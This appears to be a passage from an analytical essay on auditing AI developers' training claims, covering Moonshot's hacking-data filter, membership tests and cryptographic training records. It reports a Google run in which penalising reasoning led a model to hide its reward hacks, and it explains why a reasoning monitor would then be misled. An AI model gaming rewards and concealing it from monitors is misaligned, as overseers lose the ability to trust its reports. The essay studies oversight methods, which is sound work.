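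The first is Moonshot's statement that it had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the model's growing hacking skill to security content in its general mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and that it removed both. Mid-training comes between the initial training on web text and the later training that shapes a model's answers.

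Moonshot AI's statement covers less than it might seem to. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so anything K3 learned about hacking in its initial training would have carried over. The statement could still be true even if an ordinary membership test flagged old articles about software exploits as training data.

A better test would use K3 as the reference model, since its weights are public too:

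1. The auditor collects articles about exploits, plus matching articles that Moonshot cannot have used.
2. The auditor measures how much the loss on each article fell between K3 and K3.1 Pro.
3. If the loss fell more on the suspect articles than on the matching ones, Moonshot probably trained on them after K3.

The auditor would need enough hardware to run two models with nearly 3 trillion parameters each. Finding matching articles would be harder, because the articles that Moonshot cannot have used are mostly new and describe new flaws. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 matched pairs to detect training on a collection, with a checkpoint from just before the relevant training stage as their reference. Much more training separates K3 from K3.1 Pro, so the auditor would probably need more than 87 pairs.

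The reinforcement learning would be harder still to check, because it leaves weak traces in a model's predictions of fixed text. DIBA, which compares how often a model solves a problem before and after training, would probably give false positives. On Moonshot's own test, the share of software flaws that the model could exploit rose from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro, supposedly without any training on security tasks, and DIBA tends to misclassify this kind of general improvement as membership.

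If the auditor found nothing, Moonshot might have removed the articles, trained on them too few times to leave a trace, or trained on other articles that weren't on the auditor's list. Moonshot could make the result much more informative, without revealing any training data, by letting the auditor run the same test on the version of the model it trained without the cuts, which scored 90.5%. That version would serve as a positive control. If the test detected security articles in it but not in the released version, that would be good evidence that the filter had worked as described.

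Such a result still wouldn't show that the model can't hack, and Moonshot doesn't claim that it can't. To check how much capability remains, an auditor should give the model real flaws to exploit. In Moonshot's test, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The flaws are recent and come from widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can run a similar test, with or without fine-tuning the model first.

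They can't check the effect of the cuts, though, because they don't have the uncut version. Maier welcomes the comparison as a rare one and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same. Its strength as evidence depends on the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and independent results, the gap between 90.5% and 81% would be about 1.9 standard errors, which could be luck. With 400 such tasks, it would be about 3.9.

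### Google's accidental penalty

The second statement concerns a disposition. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally penalized a model during a training run for what it wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task.

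Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often by the end of the run, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

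Google says this was a small run and not part of any production model. This absence claim about training history implies that Google's products did not learn from this run to hide shortcuts. The usual membership tests could not check the claim, because the penalty acted on text the model itself had written and an outsider has no document to test. DIBA would need the training prompts, token probabilities and a copy of the model from before the run.

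An outsider could test the behaviour directly by giving the model tasks with tempting shortcuts and counting how often it takes one without saying so. Distinguishing a rate of 11% from one of 36% would take about 35 reward hacks from each of two models, for 80% power at a one-sided false positive rate of 5%. If a model takes the shortcut in one task out of a hundred, the test would need about 3,500 tasks per model. The auditor would also need to compare the model with a similar one trained without the penalty, and to see the model's full reasoning, because a summary could leave out an admission.

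An auditor who only searched the model's reasoning for mentions of shortcuts could be badly misled. An honest model would mention few shortcuts, but so would a model that had learned to hide them. In Google's run, such an auditor would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem got worse. Google could help by letting auditors test the model from the flawed run. If their method failed to detect the hidden shortcuts there, a clean result on a commercial model would mean very little.

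Even a convincing result would show only whether a production model hides shortcuts, not what caused it to. The model might hide them for a reason other than the penalty, or the penalty might have been applied and had little effect. To confirm that Google never applied the penalty to a production model, someone would have to check the model's training records.

### Guarantees instead of tests

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks regulators should rely much less on membership inference. His *Am I a Member?* (2026) treats regulation as a principal–agent problem, in which the regulator (the principal) depends on a developer (the agent) that knows more and has different interests. Papernot says that current evaluations of privacy in machine learning rely mostly on membership inference to check claims of differential privacy and unlearning. He argues that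 regulators can't rely on it alone, because the developer's extra knowledge can give the public a false sense of privacy. He wants regulators to require guarantees about the training algorithm instead, which third parties could verify using cryptography.

Evidence from deletion audits supports his concern. A developer who knows which test the regulator will use can try many unlearning settings and submit one that passes. Gulati and Wunder found four settings that would have passed a membership test on average even though they had ruined the model. A regulator who saw only the final score would not have known about the settings that failed.

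The main reply is that a test can catch a false claim without being able to prove a true one. The order test can refute a claim that a model never saw a benchmark, and a random marker can refute a claim that a developer never used a website. Both have valid false positive rates even if the developer hides everything else. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an apparent error in Pythia's documentation that nobody had suspected. Low power matters less when developers make many claims. If a test catches a false claim 20% of the time, a developer who makes ten false claims has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the results are independent.

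Guarantees also need tests, because they can be wrong or misapplied. For example, the unlearning method whose guarantee holds only for convex models did badly when an audit tested it on a neural network. Papernot's argument is compatible with testing guarantees, since he objects only to relying on the attacks alone.

I find his argument convincing for deletion and privacy, where the claim is about the influence of particular records. It helps less with capabilities and dispositions. A regulator could verify that Moonshot had filtered its data as promised and still not know how well the model can hack. But knowing that the filter had run would be somewhat useful, because *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than suppression does.

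### Records that an auditor can check

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that developers keep records from which a verifier can confirm what data produced a model. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to the training data, the code and the random seed by recording a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The seed has to be chosen in a way that the developer can't manipulate.
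2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records their hashes too.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between saved weights, repeats the training, and checks that it leads to nearly the same weights.
4. For the other segments, the verifier checks that the model had recently learned the data listed for them. Its loss on that data should have fallen more than its loss on other data.

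The last step is a membership test under much better conditions than outsiders usually have. Models temporarily overfit to the data they were just trained on, and the verifier can check for this in weights saved before the effect fades. Data from early in training may be easy to detect in those weights, even though it is nearly impossible to detect in the finished model.

This step can reveal that a developer listed data it didn't use, because the model's loss on that data won't have fallen. But it doesn't check whether the list leaves anything out, which is what matters when a developer claims not to have used a dangerous manual. An auditor who has a copy of the manual can test each set of saved weights on it. Without a copy, the auditor has to rerun the training segments and look for weights that don't match the saved ones.

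If a developer secretly added data to five of a training run's 1,000 segments, a verifier who repeated 50 segments chosen at random would have about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five. To raise the chance to 80%, the verifier would have to repeat about 28% of the run, which could cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model. The verifier would also have to allow for rounding differences between machines, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a small change within that allowance.

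The two cases from October suggest that a list of documents fixed in advance isn't enough, because in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data. The developer would also have to record the prompts, the model's answers, the scores they received and the program that scored them. Google's accidental penalty was in the scoring, so a record of the training texts alone could have missed it.

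Developers are unlikely to show this much to outsiders. They could instead let a trusted inspector examine the records on their premises, or use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system that proves a developer trained a model correctly on data it had committed to, while keeping both the data and the model secret. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each training step took more than ten minutes to prove. Kimi K3 has about 280,000 times as many parameters, so such proofs are far from practical for the models that regulators worry about most.

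A proof that keeps the data secret also doesn't show what the data contains. The developer would need to prove a second statement, for example, that no document in the committed data shares a run of 50 tokens with a certain manual. That would rule out copies of the manual but not paraphrases of it. For a disposition, it is often unclear what the developer should prove. For instance, a verifier with a complete and accurate record of the insecure-code experiment would see only coding tasks.
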